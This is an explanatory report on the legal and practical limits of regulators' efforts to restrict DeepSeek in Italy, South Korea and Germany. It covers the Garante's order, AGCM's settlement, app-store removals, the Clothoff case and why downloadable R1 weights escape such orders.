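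Two consumer organisations, Altroconsumo and Euroconsumers, complained to the Garante the same day. In their *Notification pursuant to Article 144* (2025), they asked for an urgent temporary restriction on DeepSeek's processing. They argued that the Garante could act alone because DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, and they cited the Garante's 2024 decision against OpenAI. That decision was later annulled, but the annulment does not affect this argument, because DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, had not set up a company in the EU. In September 2025, DeepSeek told AGCM that it had no offices outside China.

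On Wednesday the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, told the news agency ANSA, "I don't know if it's bound to us or not" (quoted in TechRadar, *DeepSeek disappears from the Italian App Store and Google Play Store*, 2025).

The companies replied that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to what they did. The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), dates the reply to Wednesday, but the press release announcing it, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), gives Thursday as the day the reply arrived.

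On Thursday 30 January the Garante's four members met and ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy. They had been more careful than with ChatGPT, since they had asked questions first and the whole board voted. They also described the people covered as "located" in Italy instead of "established" there, and a geoblock can match location more closely.

The Garante found that the companies had failed to cooperate, because their letter left its main questions unanswered. Their privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. They had not appointed a representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires of foreign companies that serve people there. (The Garante dated the policy 5 December 2025, ten months after its own order, and presumably meant 2024.)

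It also objected to the storage of users' data in China, which it treated as a breach of the GDPR's security rule. The consumer organisations had relied instead on the rules for transferring data abroad. One likely reason is that lawyers usually read the transfer rules as covering data that one organisation sends to another, whereas DeepSeek's users gave their data directly to a Chinese company.

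### Who removed the app

DeepSeek removed the app in Italy itself. The companies said so in their letter, and AGCM later wrote that DeepSeek had taken the app down "voluntarily". Both statements rely on DeepSeek's own account, but the other evidence is consistent with it. The app was gone a day before the Garante issued its order, and it remained available in Britain and other EU countries. If Apple or Google had removed the app over safety concerns, they would probably have removed it in those countries too. The timing suggests that DeepSeek was reacting to the Garante's questions.

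Some press reports gave the Garante a larger role. Silicon UK wrote that the Garante had asked the government to block the app, but neither the order nor the press release contains such a request. CPO Magazine's *Deepseek Disappears From App Stores in Italy as Data Protection Authority Investigates* describes the order as keeping the app out of Italy until DeepSeek addressed the privacy concerns. This is more accurate, although the order covered the whole service, including the website.

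### Provisional or definitive

Accounts also differ on how long the order was meant to last. The consumer organisations had asked for a temporary restriction, and the ChatGPT order had been temporary. The Garante instead imposed a "definitive" limitation on DeepSeek, but it acted urgently, before completing its investigation, and reserved the right to decide otherwise once the investigation ended.

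In *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, the lawyer Adriano D'Ottavio reads the limitation as a ban that lasts until DeepSeek has fixed the problems. This is sensible, though the order contains no such condition and no list of changes like the one OpenAI received. "Definitive" seems to mean that the limitation has no end date and stays in force unless the Garante or a court removes it. The Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, a summary of its annual report published on 2 July 2026, opens its account of the year with the DeepSeek limitation and does not mention lifting it.

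### What still worked

The Garante's staff checked the service on the day of the order. They could not find the app in either store, and the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it. The website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, but it attributed this to large-scale attacks on its systems, and existing users could log in normally.

The app also kept working on phones that already had it, according to users cited by CPO Magazine. It still worked on those phones some months later, when Alessandro Longo described the Garante's difficulties in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore (*Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*). Longo remarked that the word "blocks" in the Garante's January headline sounded optimistic in hindsight.

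Only new downloads of the app had become harder. A VPN alone did not help because, as Eamonn Maguire of the VPN provider Proton told TechRadar, it does not change the location of a person's app store account. But anyone with a phone could open DeepSeek's website in the phone's browser, so few people had a reason to look for a workaround. Those who did not want to use DeepSeek's servers could download its models.

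In *Italy Blocks DeepSeek*, Márquez expected that a company that denied operating in Italy would be unlikely to restrict its service there, and DeepSeek did not introduce a geoblock. The order was addressed only to the two companies behind DeepSeek, so nobody else was required to act when they left the site open.

### Whether the companies had a point

DeepSeek's claim that it was outside the GDPR was weak but not baseless. The Garante relied on the rule about foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Under the GDPR's preamble, a website's being accessible there does not prove such an offer, though the use of a local language or currency can indicate one. In January 2025 DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English, and the company later told AGCM that it did not advertise in Italy beyond posting news on its own social media channels. Longo's view that European law covers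 any chatbot that people can use in Europe therefore goes a little too far.

The app is the main problem for DeepSeek's argument that it had never entered the Italian market. Developers choose the countries in which Apple and Google offer their apps, and DeepSeek's app had been in the Italian stores for two weeks. The company's decision to withdraw it also strongly suggests that it had entered the market. The Garante did not make this argument. It considered it beyond doubt that DeepSeek offered its service to people in Italy, and relied mainly on the fact that the service still worked there.

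### The tools left to the Garante

The Garante warned the companies in its order that if they disobeyed, it could fine them up to the same limits that had applied to OpenAI, and they could also face a criminal penalty under Article 170 of Italy's data protection code.

A fine would have been hard to collect. The companies had no Italian office, and their chatbot was free, so there was probably little money in Italy to seize. The Garante's summary of its work in 2025 mentions no fine against DeepSeek, although an authority would normally announce one.

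Italy also seems not to have pursued DeepSeek through the criminal courts. The Garante reported 65 suspected crimes to prosecutors in 2025, up from 16 the year before. Fifty-four concerned the sharing of sexual images without consent. It also lists the monitoring of workers, unauthorised computer access and false statements to the Garante. Even with a report about DeepSeek, prosecutors would have had to pursue managers in China.

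The Garante tried to get help from internet access companies by writing to AIIP, an association of Italian internet providers. It pointed out DeepSeek's infringement but did not ask for a block, because no Italian law allowed it to demand one. AIIP said it was open to dialogue but did not block DeepSeek. Even a block by all its members would not have covered customers of TIM, WindTre or Fastweb, three of the largest providers, which do not belong to AIIP.

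According to Longo, the Garante told Il Sole 24 Ore that it could not enforce its decisions without a way to block unlawful services in Italy. It was considering asking Parliament for a new law and sought help from AGCOM, the communications authority, which already has blocking powers in some fields. Italian law requires internet providers to block sites that breach copyright or offer illegal betting, for example.

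Such a power can work quickly against a foreign company. In July 2026, AGCOM ordered access providers to block Escort Advisor, a site run by the Swiss company DonTouch, because the site did not check its users' ages. The providers had two days to comply, and the block was to last until DonTouch met AGCOM's requirements, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Agcom*. Like DeepSeek, DonTouch had no base in the EU, but in its case a 2023 law on age checks for pornography let AGCOM give orders to companies in Italy.

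AGCOM did claim authority over DeepSeek in November 2025, on a different ground. It reasoned in *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025) that the chatbot searches the web, combines the results with information the model already holds and returns a single answer. It therefore treated DeepSeek as a kind of search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. AGCOM reserved the right to act on any breaches of that law, but it ordered no block and did not mention the Garante's limitation.

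### The competition authority's case

AGCOM had been asked for an opinion on a consumer law case that AGCM was already bringing against DeepSeek. AGCM complained that DeepSeek did not warn people clearly enough that its chatbot could produce made-up information. The only warning in the chat window, "AI-generated, for reference only", was in English even when the user wrote in Italian.

At first DeepSeek ignored this authority as well. AGCM tried to send it notice of the case on 2 April 2025, got no reply and published the notice in its bulletin in June. In late August DeepSeek asked to see the file. By September it had lawyers in Milan, and it attended a hearing and offered to make changes, which AGCM made binding on 16 December. AGCM closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law.

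The changes show that DeepSeek expected to keep serving Italians. In its *Formulario impegni* (2025), DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box and another after answers on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The final version added a warning to the registration page, just above the sign-up button. DeepSeek also promised to train its staff in Italian consumer law and to reduce false answers. The promises had no end date.

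DeepSeek also agreed to translate its terms of use and show the Italian version to anyone with an Italian IP address. AGCM called this the first national version of the site. That commitment is hard to reconcile with the claim that DeepSeek had no plans to enter the Italian market. It also means that the company can recognise most visitors from Italy and could block them, so its failure to geoblock the country was a choice.

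The best direct evidence of access comes from AGCM's disagreement with AGCOM about whether DeepSeek was a search engine. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the Garante's order, AGCM's officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a Dalida song with almost the same title. DeepSeek replied conversationally, and it also explained Pythagoras's theorem when asked. AGCM concluded that the chatbot often answers without searching.

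Each of these exchanges involved the kind of service that the Garante had told DeepSeek to stop providing to people in Italy. AGCM was improving the registration page of a service that the Garante had ordered to stop handling Italians' data, and its decision does not mention that order. The two decisions do not strictly conflict in law, since AGCM never required DeepSeek to stay open and could not make its data processing lawful.

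DeepSeek's readiness to deal with AGCM probably had more to do with how easy it was to comply than with respect for one authority over the other. AGCM can fine a company between 10,000 and 10 million euros for breaking such promises, and suspend its business for up to 30 days if it does so repeatedly. But AGCM would have about as much trouble enforcing these penalties in China as the Garante would. AGCM's concerns could be met with translations and warnings, while satisfying the Garante would have required DeepSeek to shut out its Italian users or change how it handled their data.

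### Access in 2026

AGCM's settlement with DeepSeek appeared in the regulator's bulletin on 5 January, and Reuters covered it that day in *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026). DeepSeek had until about mid-March to put its changes in place. On 30 April, Reuters reported, AGCM announced the settlement again, together with similar ones with the French company Mistral AI and the Turkish company Scaleup.

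The website therefore appears to have stayed open to Italians in 2026, with the Garante's limitation still formally in force. It is less clear whether the app has returned to the Italian stores. The April announcement referred to warnings on "websites and apps", but it covered three companies, so the apps may not include DeepSeek's.

### Clothoff

The Garante met a similar problem with Clothoff, a website that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Its operator, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3, is a company in the British Virgin Islands. The Garante opened an investigation with a formal request for information on 6 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*. On 1 October it ordered the company to immediately limit its processing of the data of users in Italy.

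The Garante found that the company behind ClothOff did nothing effective to keep children off the site or to stop people uploading photos of children. The company also lacked proper safeguards for the data of the people pictured, and the word "Fake" on the finished images was barely visible (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*). Like DeepSeek, it had failed to give the Garante adequate information (datenschutz notizen, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders an immediate stop to deepfake app*).

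The Garante called this limitation provisional, unlike the one against DeepSeek, but it too depended on a company outside Italy to carry it out. It also fell short of its purpose of protecting victims, because blocking Italian users would not stop someone in Spain from uploading a photo of a woman in Rome.

The Garante next turned to people within its reach, and on 18 December 2025 it formally warned users of deepfake services (Garante, *Delibera 18 dicembre 2025*, 2025). According to its annual summary, these services included Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff. It warned that making and sharing deepfakes without the consent of the people shown could seriously violate their rights and lead to penalties, and might also be a crime. An authority can enforce this against a user in Italy, but it first has to identify who made the image.

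Since 2 December 2026, the EU has barred companies from offering apps that can undress people in photos unless the apps have adequate safeguards against doing so without consent. The maximum fine is 35 million euros. Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis tested the ten most popular sites and could reach nine of them from at least two EU countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. Eight of the ten removed clothing from a test image of a woman who did not exist, and six undressed her completely for free. The only safeguard the researchers found was a tick box to confirm consent.

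Zazoom's *L'UE ha bandito le app che spogliano le donne con l'IA* (2026) reports that many such apps were still available in Italy. The findings appeared within days of the ban's start, so they are better evidence of how few sites complied unprompted than of how well authorities will enforce the ban. Cavalli (2026) points out in *Stretta Ue ai siti che denudano, ma il divieto nasce zoppo* that the prime minister appoints the director of the agency responsible for enforcing it in Italy. It is unclear whether Clothoff itself ever shut out Italian users.

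## Removing an app from the stores: DeepSeek in South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek withdrew its app from the Italian stores before the Garante issued any order. Regulators in South Korea and Germany sought to have the app removed. In February 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission asked DeepSeek to suspend new downloads, and DeepSeek agreed. In June 2025, the Berlin data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google, which did not remove it.

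### What a removal stops

Apple and Google run a separate version of their stores for each country, so an app can disappear from one country's store and stay in the others. As in Italy, removing an app stops new installs, but the website and already installed apps keep working because they connect to the developer's own servers.

Removing an app from the stores mostly affects people who have not tried the service yet, and even they can use the website, move their store account to another country or, on an Android phone, install the app from outside Google's store. Copies from other sources can be dangerous. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that administrators at the US House of Representatives warned staff on 30 January 2025 that attackers were already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software.

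### The suspension in South Korea

DeepSeek entered the South Korean market on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy only in Chinese and English. The policy did not name a privacy officer or explain how and when the company would destroy people's data, both of which Korean law requires. DeepSeek had no representative in the country, so the commission e-mailed its questions. Within days the commission discovered that DeepSeek was passing users' data to other companies, including ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

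The commission thought DeepSeek would need considerable time to make the service comply with the law, so it recommended a temporary suspension, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. DeepSeek accepted. The app left the Korean versions of both stores on the evening of Saturday 15 February, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). The commission's vice-chair, Choi Jang-hyuk, announced the suspension the following Monday (Fortune, 2025). The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance* (2025) reports that DeepSeek admitted it had not fully considered Korean privacy law.

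The suspension did not restrict the website or already installed apps, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025). The commission could only advise existing users to keep personal information out of their prompts.

An official named Nam said the commission knew of no other country where DeepSeek had suspended its service voluntarily, and gave Italy as an example of a country where the authorities had suspended it. This was not quite right, since DeepSeek had withdrawn its Italian app itself. But the Korean withdrawal was the first to come with an offer to fix the problems.

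DeepSeek's removal of its app was not entirely voluntary, because the commission had recommended it during an inquiry. The commission also had a record of punishing companies for sending data abroad. It fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won (about $1.4 million) in July 2024, and in a case against the payment company Kakao Pay it used an illegal transfer to China to justify the deletion of an AI model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

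These threats do not fully explain DeepSeek's cooperation. The company had no office in South Korea or Italy, so a fine would have been almost as hard for South Korea to collect as for Italy. The commission's chair, Ko Hak-su, gave another reason on 27 March, saying that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025)).

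### What the inquiry found

The commission inspected DeepSeek in about two months, approving the results on 23 April and publishing them the next day. It had taken about five months to inspect six large AI services the year before.

DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without telling users or getting their consent. Nam Seok, the head of the commission's investigation division, said that services such as ChatGPT also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek was at fault for doing so without notice or permission, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

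The most sensitive data went to Volcano, a cloud business owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek sent it the text of users' prompts and details of their devices and networks. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to fix security weaknesses and improve the app's interface. The commission saw no need to send whole prompts for that, and DeepSeek stopped doing so on 10 April.

That was almost eight weeks after the app was removed from the stores. The suspension protected people who had not yet installed DeepSeek, but the app apparently kept sending existing users' prompts to Volcano until the inquiry was nearly over.

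The inquiry also addressed DeepSeek's statement in its privacy policy that it collected "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which could help to identify a person by how they type. South Korea's intelligence service and the US state of Oregon both cited this as a danger. DeepSeek told the commission that it had written the passage before deciding what data to collect and had never gathered such data. It then removed the passage.

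### How many Koreans were using it

The commission put the number of daily users at about 50,000 before the suspension and estimated that the transfers had affected 1.5 million, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The second figure seems to come from the first:

50,000 users a day × 30 days = 1,500,000

If so, it counts each person once for every day they used DeepSeek. The number of different people could be anywhere from 50,000, if the same people came back every day, to nearly 1.5 million, if hardly anyone returned.

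Both figures cover the month before the suspension, so they can't show whether people used DeepSeek less during it or came back afterwards. Even a fall in daily users would be hard to interpret, because many people try a much-discussed new app once or twice and then lose interest.

### The return of the Korean app

DeepSeek made several of the changes before the commission finished its review. On 17 March it began letting users opt out of having their prompts used for training. On 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean. It also introduced age checks after the commission pointed out that it had none, according to GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek’s Privacy Practices* (2025).

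In April, the commission recommended that DeepSeek find a proper legal basis for sending data abroad, destroy the prompts it had already sent to Volcano and appoint a representative in South Korea. Lee (2025) reported in *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* that the commission could open a formal investigation if DeepSeek refused. If DeepSeek accepted, the recommendations would become binding orders under Korean law, and the company would have 60 days to report on its compliance.

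The Personal Information Protection Commission let DeepSeek decide when to restart downloads. The company restarted them on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension began and two days before the date on the commission's English notice of the results.

Accounts differ on how much DeepSeek had agreed to by then. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it had accepted the commission's recommendations only in part. *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) reports that DeepSeek formally notified the commission that it accepted them. The first account may be based only on the new privacy policy, which could not show whether DeepSeek had deleted anything.

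Asia Business Daily reported that the new policy named the four foreign companies that received users' data and gave an e-mail address where users could refuse the transfer. The data could still go to China, but DeepSeek now had to disclose this.

Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, at the final of a competition for the year's best examples of "proactive administration", so the commission evidently considered its handling of the case a success.

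### The Berlin notice

Each German state has its own data protection authority, and several of them opened a joint inquiry into DeepSeek on 14 February 2025. On 6 May the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, gave DeepSeek the choice of withdrawing its apps from the German stores, stopping its transfers of personal data to China, or meeting the GDPR's conditions for those transfers. Withdrawing the apps would not have ended the transfers, because Germans could still have used the website.

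DeepSeek did none of the three, but it did not ignore European law altogether. It had added a section on European users to its privacy policy in February, and on 28 May, a week after the Greek authority ordered it to, it appointed a company in Vienna as its EU representative. These steps are hard to reconcile with its statement to the Garante in January that the GDPR did not apply to it.

On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Authorities normally punish GDPR breaches with fines, as Heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* points out. But Berlin could not have enforced a fine in China, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. It would have had the same problem enforcing an order to DeepSeek, as the Garante had already discovered.

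Kamp could not order the stores to act either. The GDPR gives her power over companies that control or process personal data, and Apple and Google only distribute DeepSeek's app. She instead used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which lets anyone report illegal content to a company that hosts it. The DSA defines illegal content broadly enough to include an app whose service breaks EU law.

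The company must consider the report carefully, decide within a reasonable time and tell the sender its decision. It does not have to agree with the report. Its main risk is liability, because a host that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its legal protection. But a report establishes that knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. This test works for a pirated film or a counterfeit handbag, but it is much harder to apply to a dispute about whether data in China has enough protection.

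Under Article 16 of the DSA, a public authority has no more power than a private citizen. The DSA also has rules for official orders against illegal content, but an authority can issue one only if another law empowers it to, and Kamp apparently had no such power over the app stores.

### What Apple and Google decided

Google said it did not intend to remove the app, while Apple had not replied by August, according to Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025). Apple later refused as well. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, records both refusals but not the companies' reasons.

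Kamp planned to challenge the refusals through the complaint procedure that the DSA requires large platforms to offer, which would send the question back to the same two companies. If they refused again, she could take it to an independent dispute settlement body, whose decision would not bind the companies. Christakis and Raj confirm that the app was still in both German stores at the end of January 2026, seven months after the notice.

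### Whether the app was illegal content

Kamp based her case on Article 46 of the GDPR, which requires safeguards when a company transfers personal data to a country, such as China, whose protections the EU has not recognised as adequate. She argued that China's authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek's users have no effective legal remedies there.

Christakis and Raj think she may have chosen the wrong provision, because under the EDPB's guidelines, users who give their data directly to a foreign company are not making a "transfer". The Garante had avoided this problem by relying on the GDPR's security rule.

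The objection is strong for data that DeepSeek collects and keeps itself, but weaker for data it passes to others. The Berlin notice mentions transfers to "Chinese data processors", meaning separate companies that handle data on DeepSeek's behalf, and the Korean inquiry had found this kind of transfer, to Volcano. But the public notice does not name any processor, and DeepSeek had told the Korean commission that it stopped sending prompts to Volcano in April.

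Specialists can reasonably disagree about this, which helps explain why the stores did not act. To act on the notice, Google's lawyers would have had to decide a contested point of data protection law against a developer, with no court judgment to rely on.

### Why one regulator got further

Christakis and Raj say DeepSeek behaved differently in South Korea than in Germany because the Korean commission had more leverage and followed up more closely, and because the Korean market was valuable to the company. They acknowledge that a small company facing a dozen regulators may simply have dealt with them in order of importance.

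The two authorities also asked for different things. The Korean commission objected mainly to transfers that DeepSeek had hidden from users, and the company could fix most of this with a new policy, an opt-out and a change of supplier. Kamp objected to the lack of protection for data in China. DeepSeek could not change what Chinese authorities are allowed to see, so it would probably have had to store Germans' data elsewhere or leave the market. Friendlier talks probably would not have made either option much easier.

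A weakness of the Korean method is that it needs the provider's consent throughout. DeepSeek itself took the app down and put it back up, so Apple and Google had nothing to decide. If the company had refused in February, the commission would have been in much the same position as Kamp.

### The stores as a point of control

Regulators have good reasons to act through the app stores. Two companies control the usual way of installing apps on almost every phone outside China. Both have European subsidiaries, to which Kamp could address her notice. If the companies agree to remove an app, they can do so without the developer's help. In her annual report, Kamp calls the notice a pragmatic way to deal with serious breaches, and Brandstätter (2025), in *Apple, Google asked to remove DeepSeek in Germany over Chinese data transfers*, thought it could set a precedent.

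The main objection to Kamp's notice is that it asks private companies to decide whether an app is legal, which is a court's job. No court had ruled that DeepSeek's app was illegal when Kamp sent the notice, and DeepSeek had no hearing before a judge. Google also has its own chatbot, Gemini, and would have been removing a competitor. Christakis and Raj add that if authorities across the EU sent such notices, an app could be allowed in one member state's store and blocked in another's on the basis of non-binding opinions.

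It is also uncertain how much a removal would have achieved. Christakis and Raj credit "regulatory friction" with keeping DeepSeek's market share low in the West. Germany is a poor example, since the app stayed available there. If few Germans use it, that is probably for other reasons, such as bad publicity or satisfaction with ChatGPT. Even after a removal, Germans could have used DeepSeek's website, or other companies' services that run its published models.

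Kamp might have had a better chance of getting the app removed if she had first formally banned DeepSeek under the GDPR. The company would probably have disobeyed the ban, as it did in Italy. But once the time for an appeal had passed, Apple and Google would have had a final decision to rely on and far fewer legal questions to resolve themselves.

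## Models that run without their maker: downloaded copies and other hosts

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, ten days before the Garante's order. An order could have made the company close its website, app and API, but by then other people and companies had copies of R1 on their own machines, which DeepSeek could not switch off.

### The release of R1

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence has no end date. DeepSeek also allowed people to train other models on R1's answers.

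The main copy of DeepSeek-R1 is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face also has copies that others uploaded, such as *DeepSeek R1 bf16*. Academic Torrents' *DeepSeek-R1 model weights* offers the files through BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file send pieces of it to others. If Hugging Face removed every copy, the torrent would still work for as long as someone shared it.

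In late January 2025 Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that developers had already made more than 500 adapted versions of R1. People had downloaded these 2.5 million times, about five times as often as the original. Downloads don't measure how many people used R1, since one person may download several versions and one company may serve millions of customers from a single copy. Adapted versions can also multiply for years. By March 2026 Hugging Face had over 100,000 models derived from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission.

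### R1 on other companies' servers

Most people don't need to download anything, because other companies run R1 for them. In April 2025 Microsoft and Meta were hosting the model on their own servers, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* adds the AI search company Perplexity. The chipmaker Nvidia also offers R1 through an API, as NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1* shows. (Meta is a surprising name on the list, since it does not normally rent out computing power, and neither news report explains who could use its copy.)

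In mid-April, Italy's limitation and South Korea's suspension of app downloads were both in force, but they applied only to DeepSeek's own service. To act against Microsoft's copy, the Garante would have needed a separate complaint about how Microsoft handled people's data, and the Irish regulator would normally have led that case.

### Who can run a copy

The main obstacle to running a model at home is memory, because the computer has to keep all the parameters at hand. The amount needed is roughly

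memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

R1 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek published them at 8 bits each, so the full model needs about 671 GB. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs about 3.5 GB. Both also need some working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation.

A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H800 has 80 GB of memory, so the full R1 needs at least nine of them. Servers usually hold eight, so R1 needs two servers, and the example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper, uses 16 chips. R1 activates only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, but this reduces calculation rather than memory, since the next token may need different parameters. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits reduces the memory needed to about 336 GB, with some loss of accuracy. A workstation with 512 GB of ordinary memory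 could hold that, though it would generate text slowly.

Downloading is much easier. At 100 megabits per second, the full 671 GB takes about 15 hours and the 3.5 GB file takes under five minutes.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by taking existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family and training them further on reasoning that R1 had generated. Ollama is a free program for running models at home, and its page *deepseek r1:671b fp16* lists a one-line command for each of the six. Someone who says they have DeepSeek on their laptop almost certainly means one of these smaller models.

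The table shows how much memory five of the small models and the full model need at 4 bits, along with DeepSeek's own test scores for the models before their weights were rounded. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four choices, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
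|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| 671 billion (R1) | 336 GB | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter version keeps most of R1's ability and fits on an expensive gaming graphics card. The 7-billion-parameter version runs on an ordinary laptop but solves little more than half as many programming problems as R1. The smallest version scores only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on the science questions. All three tests require step-by-step reasoning, which DeepSeek trained the small models to do, so the gap with R1 is probably wider for everyday questions that depend on knowing many facts.

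### Open-weight models in late 2026

R1 is now an old model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, September 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

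A congressional report from November, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gives an example of that lag. In April, Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model as too dangerous for general release. Five months later, an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's. The committees add that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

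The committees present this as proof that a comfortable six-month lead has gone, but five months is within the British range, so the two accounts hardly differ on the size of the gap. A regulator's order against a closed model can keep a capability scarce for roughly the length of that gap, until someone publishes an equivalent.

New models may become harder to get, though this would not affect copies of R1. According to the committees, some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

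### What Italians could download in April 2023

OpenAI had not published the models behind ChatGPT, so Italians who wanted to run a chatbot themselves during the ban needed a substitute. The best models people could download were based on LLaMA, which Meta had released to approved researchers in February 2023. Someone leaked the weights through BitTorrent about a week later, and in March a free program called llama.cpp made the smaller versions usable on a laptop. On 30 March, the date of the Garante's order, researchers from several American universities announced Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA with 13 billion parameters (about 6.5 GB when stored at 4 bits each). They estimated its quality at about 90% of ChatGPT's, but only by having GPT-4 grade the answers to 80 questions. LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, but on 12 April the software company Databricks released Dolly 2.0, a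 weaker model that businesses could use freely.

The models people could download during Italy's ChatGPT ban suited hobbyists, because they took some skill to install and were weaker than ChatGPT, particularly in Italian. Using a VPN was much easier. DeepSeek's users had a better alternative in 2025, because a company with enough hardware could run the same R1 model that DeepSeek ran.

### Stopping a data flow and stopping a capability

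Downloaded copies of DeepSeek's model can help a regulator keep people's data away from the company. An organisation can run the model on its own machines "without any data flowing to China", as IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* puts it. Most of the Garante's objections would then no longer apply, since they concerned the service that DeepSeek itself ran. If a commercial host runs the model, prompts go to that host, and the user has to trust it instead of DeepSeek.

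The privacy of a local copy depends on the software around it. R1's weights are in a format that can hold numbers but no program, so they cannot send data anywhere. However, DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face carries the label "custom code", which means the model comes with program files that some software runs when loading it. A careful organisation would check those files or disconnect the machine from the internet.

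If the aim is to stop people having a capability, a downloaded copy defeats the order. The House report describes a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to press reports it cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea had kept DeepSeek's app out of the stores for ten weeks the year before, for reasons of privacy, and even a permanent removal would not have kept the model from an attacker. (The attacker may have used DeepSeek's own API rather than a local copy. In that case a geoblock might have been a nuisance, but no more than that.)

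False statements about people are a harder case. When someone complained about ChatGPT, OpenAI could filter the model's output. DeepSeek can do the same on its website, but it cannot add a filter to a copy someone else holds, and the person concerned would not know whom to ask. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly says that businesses can adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, were among the firms using Chinese open-weight models for tasks such as customer assistance and coding.

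### What the data protection authorities said about downloads

The Italian order does not mention downloaded weights. It describes DeepSeek as a service that the companies run "through app, website, software and related services". Even if "software" includes the model files, the order limits only the companies' own processing, and DeepSeek processes nothing when someone in Milan runs R1 offline.

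On 27 March 2025, while the app was still suspended, the chair of South Korea's regulator, Ko Hak-su, said that using open-source models was "fundamentally something to be encouraged", provided the authorities watched for security problems (The Asia Business Daily). This is consistent with the regulator's case, which was about where users' data went.

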